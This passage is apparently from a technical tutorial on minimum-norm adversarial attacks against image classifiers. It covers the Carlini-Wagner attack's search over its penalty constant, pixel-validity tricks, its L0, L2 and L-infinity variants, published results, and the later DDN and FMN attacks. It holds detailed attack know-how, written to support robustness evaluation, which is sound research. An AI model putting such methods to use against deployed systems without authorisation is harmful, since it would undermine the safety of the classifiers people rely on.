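The last condition only keeps the pixel values valid, but the condition on the class is hard to enforce. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains that a fixed-budget attack has an easier task, because a simple projection brings an image that has moved too far back within the budget. The class condition has no similarly simple projection. Projecting an image onto the region that the model assigns to class $t$ would mean finding the nearest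 point in that region, which is the original problem.

Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a penalty. The penalty is their margin loss $f$, here with $\kappa$ at zero, so that it disappears once the target's logit has caught up. The new problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The penalised problem allows images that the network doesn't classify as the target, but it adds a penalty of $c$ times the amount by which the target's logit trails the largest other logit. If $c$ is too small, accepting the penalty gives a lower total than changing the image enough to remove it, and the attack fails. Carlini and Wagner state that for some positive $c$, the penalised problem has the same solution as the original constrained problem. They don't give a formula for this $c$, so the attack has to search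 for it.

### The L-BFGS attack

The idea of a weighted sum is older than the Carlini-Wagner attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used it to produce the first adversarial examples for deep image classifiers. They put the constant on the distance term instead:

$$\min_{r}\; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

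Here $r$ is the change to the image. They solved this with L-BFGS, an algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. Their version kept every variable within fixed limits, and they repeated the optimisation for different values of $c$. The result is an approximation because a neural network's loss is generally not convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest region. With a convex loss, the method would find the exact minimum. It still produced adversarial examples for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. Goodfellow and colleagues later described L-BFGS as reliable but said it needed too much computation to run inside a training loop, a problem that FGSM solved.

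Dividing the whole sum by $c$ does not change where its minimum lies, so a constant of 4 on the distance has the same effect as a constant of 0.25 on the loss. A larger constant therefore produces a smaller change in the L-BFGS attack but gives more weight to misclassification in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum $c$ at which the attack succeeds, but because their constant multiplies the distance, the closest adversarial example should come from the largest $c$ that works. Carlini and Wagner describe the search as one for the $c$ that gives the closest example, which is presumably what Szegedy and colleagues meant.

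Tabacof and Valle (2015) had already moved the constant to the loss term in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, a year before the Carlini-Wagner attack. To find the lowest value that still produced an adversarial image, their program started from a tiny $c$ and doubled it until the attack succeeded. It then repeatedly halved the interval between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed. The first lower limit was zero, because at $c = 0$ only the distance counts and the best change is no change. Tabacof and Valle used cross-entropy and L-BFGS, whereas Carlini and Wagner changed the loss, the optimiser and the way the attack keeps pixels valid.

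### A linear example

A model with a single input shows what $c$ does. Suppose the correct class leads the target by 2 logits, and each unit of change reduces this lead by 4. The decision boundary then lies at a distance of $2/4 = 0.5$. With squared distance, which the L2 version of the attack uses, the attack minimises

$$\delta^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 4\delta,\; 0)$$

Before the boundary, the slope of this sum is $2\delta - 4c$, which is zero at $\delta = 2c$. For $c = 0.1$, the minimum is at $\delta = 0.2$, where the correct class still leads by 1.2 logits, so the attack fails. The sum there is $0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16$, compared with 0.25 at the boundary.

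The minimum reaches the boundary, at exactly 0.5, when $c = 0.25$, and it stays there for every larger $c$. Past 0.5 the second term is zero, so moving the input further only increases the distance.

This depends on the cut-off in the margin loss. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps falling as the target's lead grows, even after the attack has succeeded. The table shows where each loss has its minimum in this example, treated as a two-class problem.

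| c | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20, fails | 0.16, fails |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33, fails |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.19 |

With cross-entropy, only one value of $c$ puts the solution on the boundary, and a value twenty times larger more than doubles the size of the change. An L-BFGS attack therefore needs an accurate search for $c$ even with a perfect optimiser. With the margin loss, a perfect optimiser would need only a large enough $c$.

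How large that is depends on the image. If the correct class leads by $m$ logits and the lead falls by $s$ per unit of change, the boundary is at $m/s$ and the attack succeeds once

$$c \ge \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

For $m = 2$ and $s = 4$ this gives 0.25. For $m = 6$ and the same slope, the boundary lies at 1.5 and the attack needs a $c$ of 0.75. If the distance were not squared, the threshold would be $1/s$ for any lead. Carlini and Wagner use this condition to explain why some losses do badly. With squared distance, even a tiny $c$ moves the image a little, though perhaps not as far as the boundary.

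On real networks, the best $c$ varies widely between images. Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST with nine search steps and recorded the best $c$ for each image. The values ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32), a factor of about 65,000. They were often higher for adversarially trained models than for ordinary ones. This fits the linear formula, in which a more distant boundary requires a larger $c$ at the same slope, because adversarial training is supposed to move the boundary further away.

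### Why a large c still does harm

In the linear example, any sufficiently large $c$ works, so $c$ could be set to a million without a search. Carlini and Wagner found that a large $c$ had a drawback on MNIST, where they tested values from 0.01 to 100 with the margin loss. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. It always succeeded when $c$ was above 1, but the changes it found were larger.

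They attribute this to greedy descent. When $c$ is large, the distance term has almost no effect on the direction of each step, as with the losses that need a huge $c$ to start moving. Halfway to the boundary in the linear example, at $\delta = 0.25$, the distance term has a slope of 0.5. The loss term has an opposing slope of 1 at $c = 0.25$ and of 400 at $c = 100$.

With one input this makes no difference, because only one direction leads to the boundary. But an image has thousands of pixels, and the direction in which the loss falls fastest at the start may not lead to the nearest error. In the two-pixel model from the description of PGD, the wrong class's lead was $-1 + 10u + 2v - 50uv$, and following the gradient from the original image raises both pixels. A straight line in that direction meets the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.109. The nearest error is about 0.097 away, and reaching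 it requires lowering the second pixel slightly.

Once the image has crossed the boundary, $f$ is zero and the distance term can pull the image back. Each time the image crosses back, a large $c$ pushes it out again. The attack may gradually move along the boundary to a closer point, but it may also run out of steps or settle at a point that is the closest in its neighbourhood but not overall. Rony and colleagues note that a badly chosen $c$ matters most when the attack has few steps.

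For these reasons, Carlini and Wagner use the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. At that value neither term dominates, so gradient descent reduces both together instead of reducing the loss first and the distance afterwards. When they compared this rule with choosing the best $c$, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. These percentages only compare values of $c$ with one another, so they do not measure how close the attack came to the nearest adversarial example, which was unknown.

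### The binary search

The attack searches for the smallest working $c$ by running the whole optimisation once for each value it tries. The table shows this search on the linear example, where the smallest working value is 0.25.

| Run | c | Where the attack ends | Success | c must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes | 0 and 0.25 |
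| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | no | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | no | 0.1875 and 0.25 |

After each run, the search tries the value halfway between the highest $c$ known to fail and the lowest $c$ known to work, so $c$ decreases after a success and increases after a failure. The sixth run would use 0.21875. After 20 runs, the interval between the two known values would be about two millionths wide.

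If the first value fails, the search has no upper limit yet. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that doubles $c$ until a run succeeds or $c$ passes a preset limit. Starting from 0.1 in the linear example, it would try 0.2, which fails, then 0.4, which succeeds, and then the midpoint, 0.3. Carlini and Wagner use doubling alone for the L0 and L-infinity versions of the attack. For the L0 version, they suggest starting at, for example, 0.0001 and stopping at $10^{10}$, which allows at most 46 doublings.

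The attack returns the closest adversarial example from the whole search, and the program of Nicolae and colleagues also keeps the closest one found within each run. The last successful run may not produce the closest example, because on a real network runs with different values of $c$ can reach different parts of the boundary, and a larger $c$ may lead to a closer example. Binary search also assumes that every value of $c$ above some threshold succeeds and every value below it fails, which gradient descent on a network does not guarantee.

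Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps when they compared loss functions. Each step ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for every variable from its recent gradients. That makes 200,000 iterations for one image and one target class, and nine times as many if the attack tries every wrong class of a ten-class problem. Most of these iterations were a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in its first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer.

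A run can get stuck in a poor local minimum, even with this many iterations. The L2 attack can therefore start from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, so the ball shrinks as the attack finds closer ones. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can reduce the size of the change by 10%.

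The search makes the attack slow. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though still fast enough for a real attacker, at no more than a few minutes per image. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the Carlini-Wagner attack, or about two minutes each. Their own attack, which has no $c$, took less than 10 minutes for the whole set. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) mentions that a user can save time by fixing $c$ and leaving out the search. Because the best value varies so much, a fixed $c$ will fail on some images and produce needlessly large changes on others.

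### The Carlini-Wagner attack beside FGSM and PGD

FGSM and PGD have no constant $c$, because the budget already limits the size of the change. The table compares the three attacks in their usual forms.

| | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner attack (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does one step of size ε cause an error? | Is there an error within ε? | How far away is the nearest error? |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Usually cross-entropy | Squared distance plus c times the margin loss |
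| Limit on size | The step has size ε | Projection after every step | The distance term, balanced by c |
| Output | One image at the edge of the budget | One image within the budget | The closest error found, with its distance |
| Gradients per image | 1 | Steps times restarts, e.g. 100 × 20 = 2,000 | Search steps times iterations, e.g. 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 |

The attacks' computing requirements are hard to compare directly because the Carlini-Wagner attack also returns a distance, which a researcher testing a single perturbation budget does not need.

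Fixed-budget attacks can also produce distances if the researcher searches over $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which FGSM and its iterated form each succeeded, to compare them with their own attack. Cinà and colleagues do the same for all the fixed-budget attacks in their benchmark. Carlini and colleagues recommend a binary search over the budget for each image. With 100 PGD steps and ten budgets, this requires 1,000 gradients per image, far fewer than the original Carlini-Wagner settings. The search over $\epsilon$ resembles the search over $c$, but $\epsilon$ is itself a distance, whereas the distance that results from a given $c$ is unknown until the attack has run.

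### From distances to robust accuracy

The conversion in the other direction needs no further attacks. If $d_k$ is the distance to the closest error found for image $k$, and the test set has $N$ images, then

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \epsilon = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_k > \epsilon}{N}$$

Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images finds errors at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 0.5. It falls to 40% at 0.6 and to 20% at 0.9, then stays at 20% until it reaches zero at 1.5.

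An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy. If the attack finds no error for an image, that image has no distance and has to count as correct at every budget, so failed runs raise the robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy must also be calculated from the distance to the nearest wrong class, because it counts any error. A targeted attack measures the distance to one chosen class, which may be farther away. If the nearest wrong class for an image is at 0.4 and a randomly chosen target is at 0.9, the image is not robust at 0.5, but using the targeted distance would count it as robust. Carlini and Wagner choose targets in three ways, and only their "best case", which attacks every wrong class and keeps the easiest, gives the distance needed here.

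A single average can leave out much of what the curve shows. We can compare the model above, A, with a model B whose distances are 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Median distance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 1.0 | 20% | 0% |

Model A has the better mean, the two medians are equal, and the better model depends on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found similar reversals among published defences. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. All ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places when they varied the L-infinity budget. They conclude that researchers should compare whole curves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends the same for comparing attacks,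 since some papers report success at a fixed budget and others report a median distance, and readers can't derive either number from the other.

An attack may miss the nearest error, so the measured curve is never below the true one and can be far above it. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a test on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. The median L2 distance was 3.24 with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.15 with a newer attack. At an L2 budget of 2, robust accuracy is therefore above 50% when measured with the Carlini-Wagner attack but below 50% with the newer one. The gap was small on some other models, including the CIFAR-10 network from the same group, so the error on one model is a poor predictor of the error on another.

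Distances make it easy to combine attacks. For each image, a researcher can take the smallest distance that any attack found and compute the curve from those minimums. Adding attacks this way can only bring the curve closer to the true one. Scionis and colleagues build their curves this way from seven minimum-norm attacks, which do not include the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Success without a budget

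Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful if it produced the target class, however large the change, and reported success rates of 100% for their attacks. That rate alone does not measure how robust a model is, since any attack should succeed if it can replace the whole image. Models A and B both have a success rate of 100% when the size of the change is unlimited, but at a budget of 0.5 the attack succeeds on two of the five images for A and none for B.

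For an attack without a budget, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to treat a success rate below 100% as a sign that they have applied the attack incorrectly. They recommend reporting the mean or median distance, or preferably the whole curve. A researcher who wants to give a success rate can set a maximum distance, state it, and count every adversarial example beyond it as a failure.

The dataset also limits how large a distance is believable. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. If a defence appears to have a larger median distance, the attack has missed errors that a simple search of the dataset for similar images of other digits would find.

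## Valid pixel values, the three distance measures and the original results

The penalty with weight $c$ replaces the condition on the class, but the attack still has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. A network can compute logits for a pixel of 1.3, but no image file can store a pixel brighter than white, so an attacker could not submit the result. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam for its speed, but it does not accept such limits directly, as the bounded form of L-BFGS does, so they tested three other ways to enforce them.

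### Three ways to keep pixels valid

Projection resets invalid pixels after every step, as in PGD. This can work badly with Adam and other optimisers that base each step on a running average of past gradients. If the optimiser has been raising a pixel for many steps, resetting the pixel to 1 does not reset the average, so later steps may still push it upwards after the gradient has reversed.

Clipping inside the objective lets the variables take any value and computes the loss on a clipped copy of the image, $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. The network receives 1 for a pixel whether its variable is 1.4 or 1.3. The derivative of $f$ for that pixel is therefore zero, so it gives gradient descent no information that a darker pixel would help.

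The third method, a change of variables, introduces a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel and sets

$$\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big) - x_i$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the new pixel $x_i + \delta_i$ lies between 0 and 1 for every $w_i$, and Adam can adjust $w$ without limits. Carlini and Wagner chose this method, and later descriptions of the attack, such as *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025), still include it.

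The tanh curve is nearly flat at both ends, but never completely flat. If the current pixel value is $x'_i$, the slope of the pixel with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey and only 0.02 for a pixel of 0.01. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite $w_i$. The published program for the L2 version, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), avoids this by first shrinking the image's range very slightly, which leaves a black pixel with a slope of about 0.0000005. Adam can still move such a pixel because it gives each variable its own step size. This may be one reason plain gradient descent took so much longer.

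With the margin loss, the three methods gave these mean distances on MNIST:

| Target class | Change of variables | Clipping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (best case) | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random (average case) | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest (worst case) | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Every attack in the table succeeded. Clipping needed changes 12% to 24% larger than the change of variables, while projection needed changes that were the same size or about 2% smaller. The choice of method mattered much more for the weaker losses. With the loss that subtracts raw probabilities, the average-case distance was 3.22 with the change of variables and 15.06 with projection, although projection succeeded on 74% of attacks compared with 44%.

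The published L2 program leaves out the random starting points that the paper describes. Every run begins at the original image, with Adam's running averages reset, so anyone who uses the program unchanged gets no benefit from random starts.

### Rounding to 256 levels

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack searches over continuous values and rounds each one to the nearest whole number at the end. Rounding can undo the attack when $\kappa$ is zero, because the result then lies almost on the decision boundary and any change smaller than 0.5 is lost.

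Rounding is more likely to undo an attack when the changes are small. In the best case, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack changed a CIFAR-10 image by an average distance of 0.17. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, that is about 0.8 of a level each. For an MNIST digit the average was 1.36, or about 12 levels per pixel, so rounding should make little difference there. When rounding does damage an example, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search over images whose values are all whole levels.

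In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the L2 attack on 100 ImageNet photographs and rounded the results to 8 bits per colour. When the target was the next class in the numbering, the attack succeeded on 90% of the photographs, and only 32% of the pixels still differed from the original. An L2 attack normally spreads small changes over most of an image, so rounding probably erased many of them, which may explain some of the failures.

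### The L0 version

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Making a change slightly smaller does not alter the count until the change reaches exactly zero. Carlini and Wagner instead use the L2 attack to find out which pixels the attack can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change. At first this is all of them.
2. If the attack fails, stop and return the last adversarial example.
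3. If it succeeds, multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributed to lowering $f$.
4. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, freeze it there and go back to step 1, starting from the latest solution.

For example, suppose a linear model takes three pixels as input, and the target class trails by 2.1 logits. Raising the first pixel by one unit would reduce this gap by 4 logits, raising the second would reduce it by 2, and raising the third would reduce it by 1.

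| Run | Changes to the three pixels | Contributions in logits | L2 distance | Pixel to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.60, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.46 | third |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.21, 0 | 1.68, 0.42, 0 | 0.47 | second |
| 3 | 0.525, 0, 0 | 2.10, 0, 0 | 0.53 | first |
| 4 | no free pixels, so the attack fails | | | |

The attack returns the result of the third run, which changes one pixel instead of three but has a larger L2 distance. If the first pixel had started at 0.6, it could have risen by only 0.4, and the third run would have failed. The attack would then have returned an example with two changed pixels.

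The method is greedy, so it may freeze a pixel that belongs to the smallest possible set. Carlini and Wagner found that a simpler rule, freezing the pixel with the smallest change regardless of gradient, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Their printed formula selects the pixel with the lowest product of gradient and change. Taken literally, this would freeze the most useful pixel, because useful changes lower $f$ and give negative products. The code in Carlini (2016), *l0_attack.py*, uses absolute values, which fits the paper's explanation. To save time, it also freezes several pixels per round, up to nine on an MNIST digit while every pixel is still changing.

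The main earlier L0 attack was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. It works in the opposite direction, starting from the original image and changing two pixels at a time. For each pair, JSMA computes $\alpha$, the effect of raising both pixels on the target's score, and $\beta$, the effect on all the other scores together. Among the pairs with positive $\alpha$ and negative $\beta$, it picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$. One form of JSMA uses logits as the scores and another uses probabilities.

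### The L-infinity version

A penalty on the L-infinity distance affects only the pixel with the largest change at each step. Suppose an attack has changed two pixels by 0.50 and 0.49. At each step, the misclassification term increases both changes by 0.01, while the distance term reduces the larger one by 0.025. After one step the changes are 0.485 and 0.500, and after two they are 0.495 and 0.485. The two pixels keep alternating in which has the larger change, and after six steps the largest change has fallen only to 0.485.

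Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$ (tau):

$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max\big(|\delta_i| - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

With $\tau$ at 0.40, the penalty in the example lowers both changes in every step, and after six steps they are 0.41 and 0.40. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds an adversarial example whose changes are all below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. The threshold falls below 0.13, the best-case average for MNIST, after 20 reductions, and below 0.0092, the best-case average for CIFAR-10, after 45. Because each threshold is 10% lower than the last, even a perfect optimiser could return a change up to 11% larger than necessary.

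Carlini and Wagner printed the penalty without the absolute value, which would leave darkened pixels unpenalised. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) included the absolute value in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They also replaced the shrinking threshold with a grid of 8 values of $c$ and 30 of $\tau$ on MNIST. Each combination could take up to 2,000 iterations, or 480,000 per image for the whole grid, so they tested only 100 images.

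The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains a different attack under the name Carlini & Wagner L-infinity. Nicolae and colleagues fix a budget $\epsilon$ and use a tanh function to confine each pixel to the values the budget allows. With a budget of 0.3, for example, a pixel of 0.9 must stay between 0.6 and 1. The attack then minimises the margin loss alone, without a distance term or a threshold. Because the budget is fixed, the result doesn't estimate the distance to the nearest error.

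### The comparison with earlier attacks

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared the three versions of their attack with the best attacks then available. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the first 1,000 test images and trained one undefended network for each dataset. On ordinary images, the MNIST network was 99.5% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate. The best CIFAR-10 networks of the time reached about 95%, but Carlini and Wagner wanted to use the same design as the original work on defensive distillation.

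Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, an untargeted attack by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image so that it can calculate the nearest decision boundary. In a linear model, the distance to a boundary is the correct class's lead over the other class divided by the length of that lead's gradient. Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool takes a step towards the calculated point and repeats the calculation until the network misclassifies the image. Because DeepFool does not aim at a chosen class, Carlini and Wagner compared it only with their best case.

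The table gives the mean distance over successful attacks. Attacks succeeded every time unless a percentage follows the distance.

| Distance and attack | MNIST, best case | MNIST, average case | CIFAR-10, best case | CIFAR-10, average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 |
| L0: JSMA with logits | 20 | 56 | 20 | 58 |
| L0: JSMA with probabilities | 17 | 45 | 25 | 110 |
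| L2: Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| L2: DeepFool | 2.11 | – | 0.85 | – |
| L-infinity: Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 |
| L-infinity: FGSM | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| L-infinity: iterated FGSM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 |

The L0 version had the clearest advantage. It changed 16 pixels to reach a random target class on MNIST, while JSMA changed 45 or 56. In L2, DeepFool needed a change five times larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack did on CIFAR-10, but only 1.6 times larger on MNIST. Images that the network already misclassifies probably lower the CIFAR-10 distances for both attacks, because they need no change in the best case. If a fifth of the distances were zero, the mean of the others would be about 0.21 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

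The average-case L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST is about half the 3.47 from the tests of loss functions and pixel limits. Carlini and Wagner do not explain the difference. They may have reported squared distances in the earlier tests, since 1.76 squared is about 3.1.

In L-infinity, iterated FGSM came close to the new attack. On CIFAR-10, its distance for a random target was 0.014, compared with 0.013 for the new attack. In the best case, its distance was smaller, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, which contradicts the paper's statement that its attacks found closer examples for every distance measure and dataset. Iterated FGSM also ran with a fixed step of 1/256, half of its best-case distance, so a smaller step might have improved its results.

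The Carlini-Wagner attack's advantage can be larger on a defended network. Na and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Its robust accuracy was 60.2% under iterated FGSM and 46% under the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second figure comes from only 100 images, so it could be off by about ten points. The comparison also favours the Carlini-Wagner attack because iterated FGSM took only about 80 steps.

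### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a pre-trained classifier with 1,000 classes, on 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly. To save time, they approximated the best case by trying 100 random target classes for each photograph.

| Distance and attack | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Carlini-Wagner | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
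| L2: Carlini-Wagner | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L2: DeepFool | 0.91 | – | – |
| L-infinity: Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| L-infinity: FGSM | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | fails |
| L-infinity: iterated FGSM | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

JSMA could not run on images of this size because each has 268,203 colour values, and comparing all pairs would take about $2^{36}$ operations at every step. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 410 pixels on average for a random target. This is 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for an MNIST digit.

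All three L-infinity attacks needed a change of 0.004 in the untargeted test, which is about one level out of 255. Rounding removes any smaller change, so the test could not show whether one attack was better than the others. The targeted results do favour the Carlini-Wagner attack, which needed a third of the change that iterated FGSM needed for the least likely class. Carlini and Wagner write that they could obtain any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, but the targeted distances of 0.006 and 0.01 are about 1.5 and 2.5 levels.

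### Running costs

Carlini and Wagner estimated that the L2 and L-infinity versions of their attack were 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, except for iterated FGSM, where the factor was 10. They estimated that the L0 version took 2 to 10 times as long as JSMA, which they had first made 50 times faster. They did not give exact times because their L2 program attacked hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, while the L0 and L-infinity programs did not.

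Xu and colleagues published running times in seconds per image on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The targeted attacks in the table aim at the next class in the numbering.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | – | 0.4 | 60.2 |
| JSMA | 0.8 | 8.4 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
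| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 51.2 | 225 | 211 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 68.8 | 367 | 608 |

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the L-infinity version took over 1,000 times as long as iterated FGSM on every dataset, far more than the estimated factor of 10. Part of the gap is probably because they ran iterated FGSM at a single budget, whereas Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest budget at which it worked. The L2 version was much faster than the other two, and on ImageNet it was faster than DeepFool. In the notes in his L2 program, Carlini calls this version the most efficient and recommends it as the primary attack for testing defences. It was still too slow for adversarial training, and Rony and colleagues gave this as a reason to look for an attack that needs fewer iterations.

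## Later minimum-norm attacks that avoid the search over c

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow mainly because it repeats the whole optimisation for every value of $c$. Each run starts again from the original image, and the results of earlier runs are used only to narrow the range for $c$. Rony and colleagues ran the L2 attack with nine values of $c$ and up to 10,000 iterations for each. Even with early stopping, it averaged 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet.

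Cutting the number of iterations makes the attack much weaker. Rony and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations in total and tuned the settings for each dataset. Trying four values of $c$ for 25 iterations each raised the median distance on ImageNet from 0.40 to 1.34, and using all 100 iterations on one fixed $c$ raised it to 0.96. On MNIST, the fixed $c$ reached the hardest target class for only 31.7% of digits, compared with 100% for the full search.

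Later attacks need only one run, because they adjust either a limit on the distance or the weight of the penalty after every step.

### Decoupling Direction and Norm

Decoupling Direction and Norm, or DDN, is an L2 attack that Rony and colleagues published in 2018. It has no distance term. The gradient decides only the direction of the perturbation $\delta$, and a separate limit $\epsilon$ sets its length. Unlike the budget of a fixed-budget attack, this $\epsilon$ changes at every step:

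1. Compute the gradient $g$ that raises the cross-entropy loss, rescale it to length $\alpha$ and add it to the perturbation: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
2. If the image before this step was already adversarial, shrink the limit to $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$. Otherwise, raise it to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$.
3. Rescale $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$, add it to the original image and reset any invalid pixels.

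Rony and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05 and reduced $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 during the run. The attack returns the closest adversarial example it found at any step.

In the linear example from the search over $c$, the decision boundary was at a distance of 0.5. If DDN starts with $\epsilon = 1$, its first step raises the limit to 1.05, which is far enough to cause an error. The limit then falls by 5% per step until it reaches 0.512 and then 0.486, where the model classifies the input correctly again. From there the limit alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each pair of steps multiplies the limit by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, and after 33 steps the attack has found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.501.

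Cross-entropy worked poorly in the Carlini-Wagner attack because the size of its gradient varies so much. DDN can use cross-entropy because every step has a set length and the loss doesn't have to be balanced against a distance term. A gradient that rounds to exactly zero would still stop DDN, since it has no direction.

The table compares untargeted attacks on undefended networks, with 1,000 images per dataset.

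| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner: median L2 | Gradients | DDN, 100 steps: median L2 | DDN, 1,000 steps: median L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.412 | 54,007 | 1.451 | 1.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet | 0.398 | 21,309 | 0.323 | 0.319 |

With 100 gradients, DDN came within 3% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's distance on MNIST and found closer examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although it failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images. The Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with a mean distance of 0.280 compared with 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 steps.

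Neither attack found the closest example for every image. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5 was 73.0% with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 69.9% with DDN. Using the closest example that either attack or DeepFool found for each image lowered robust accuracy to 67.3%.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended this approach to the L0, L1 and L-infinity distances. (The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.) Their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm or FMN, uses the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. If $m$ is the number of logits by which the correct class leads, FMN sets its limit as follows:

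- Until it has found an adversarial example, $\epsilon = \|\delta\|_p + m/\|\nabla m\|_q$, which is the distance to the boundary if the model is linear around the current image.
- If it has found one but the model classifies the current image correctly, $\epsilon \leftarrow (1+\gamma)\epsilon$.
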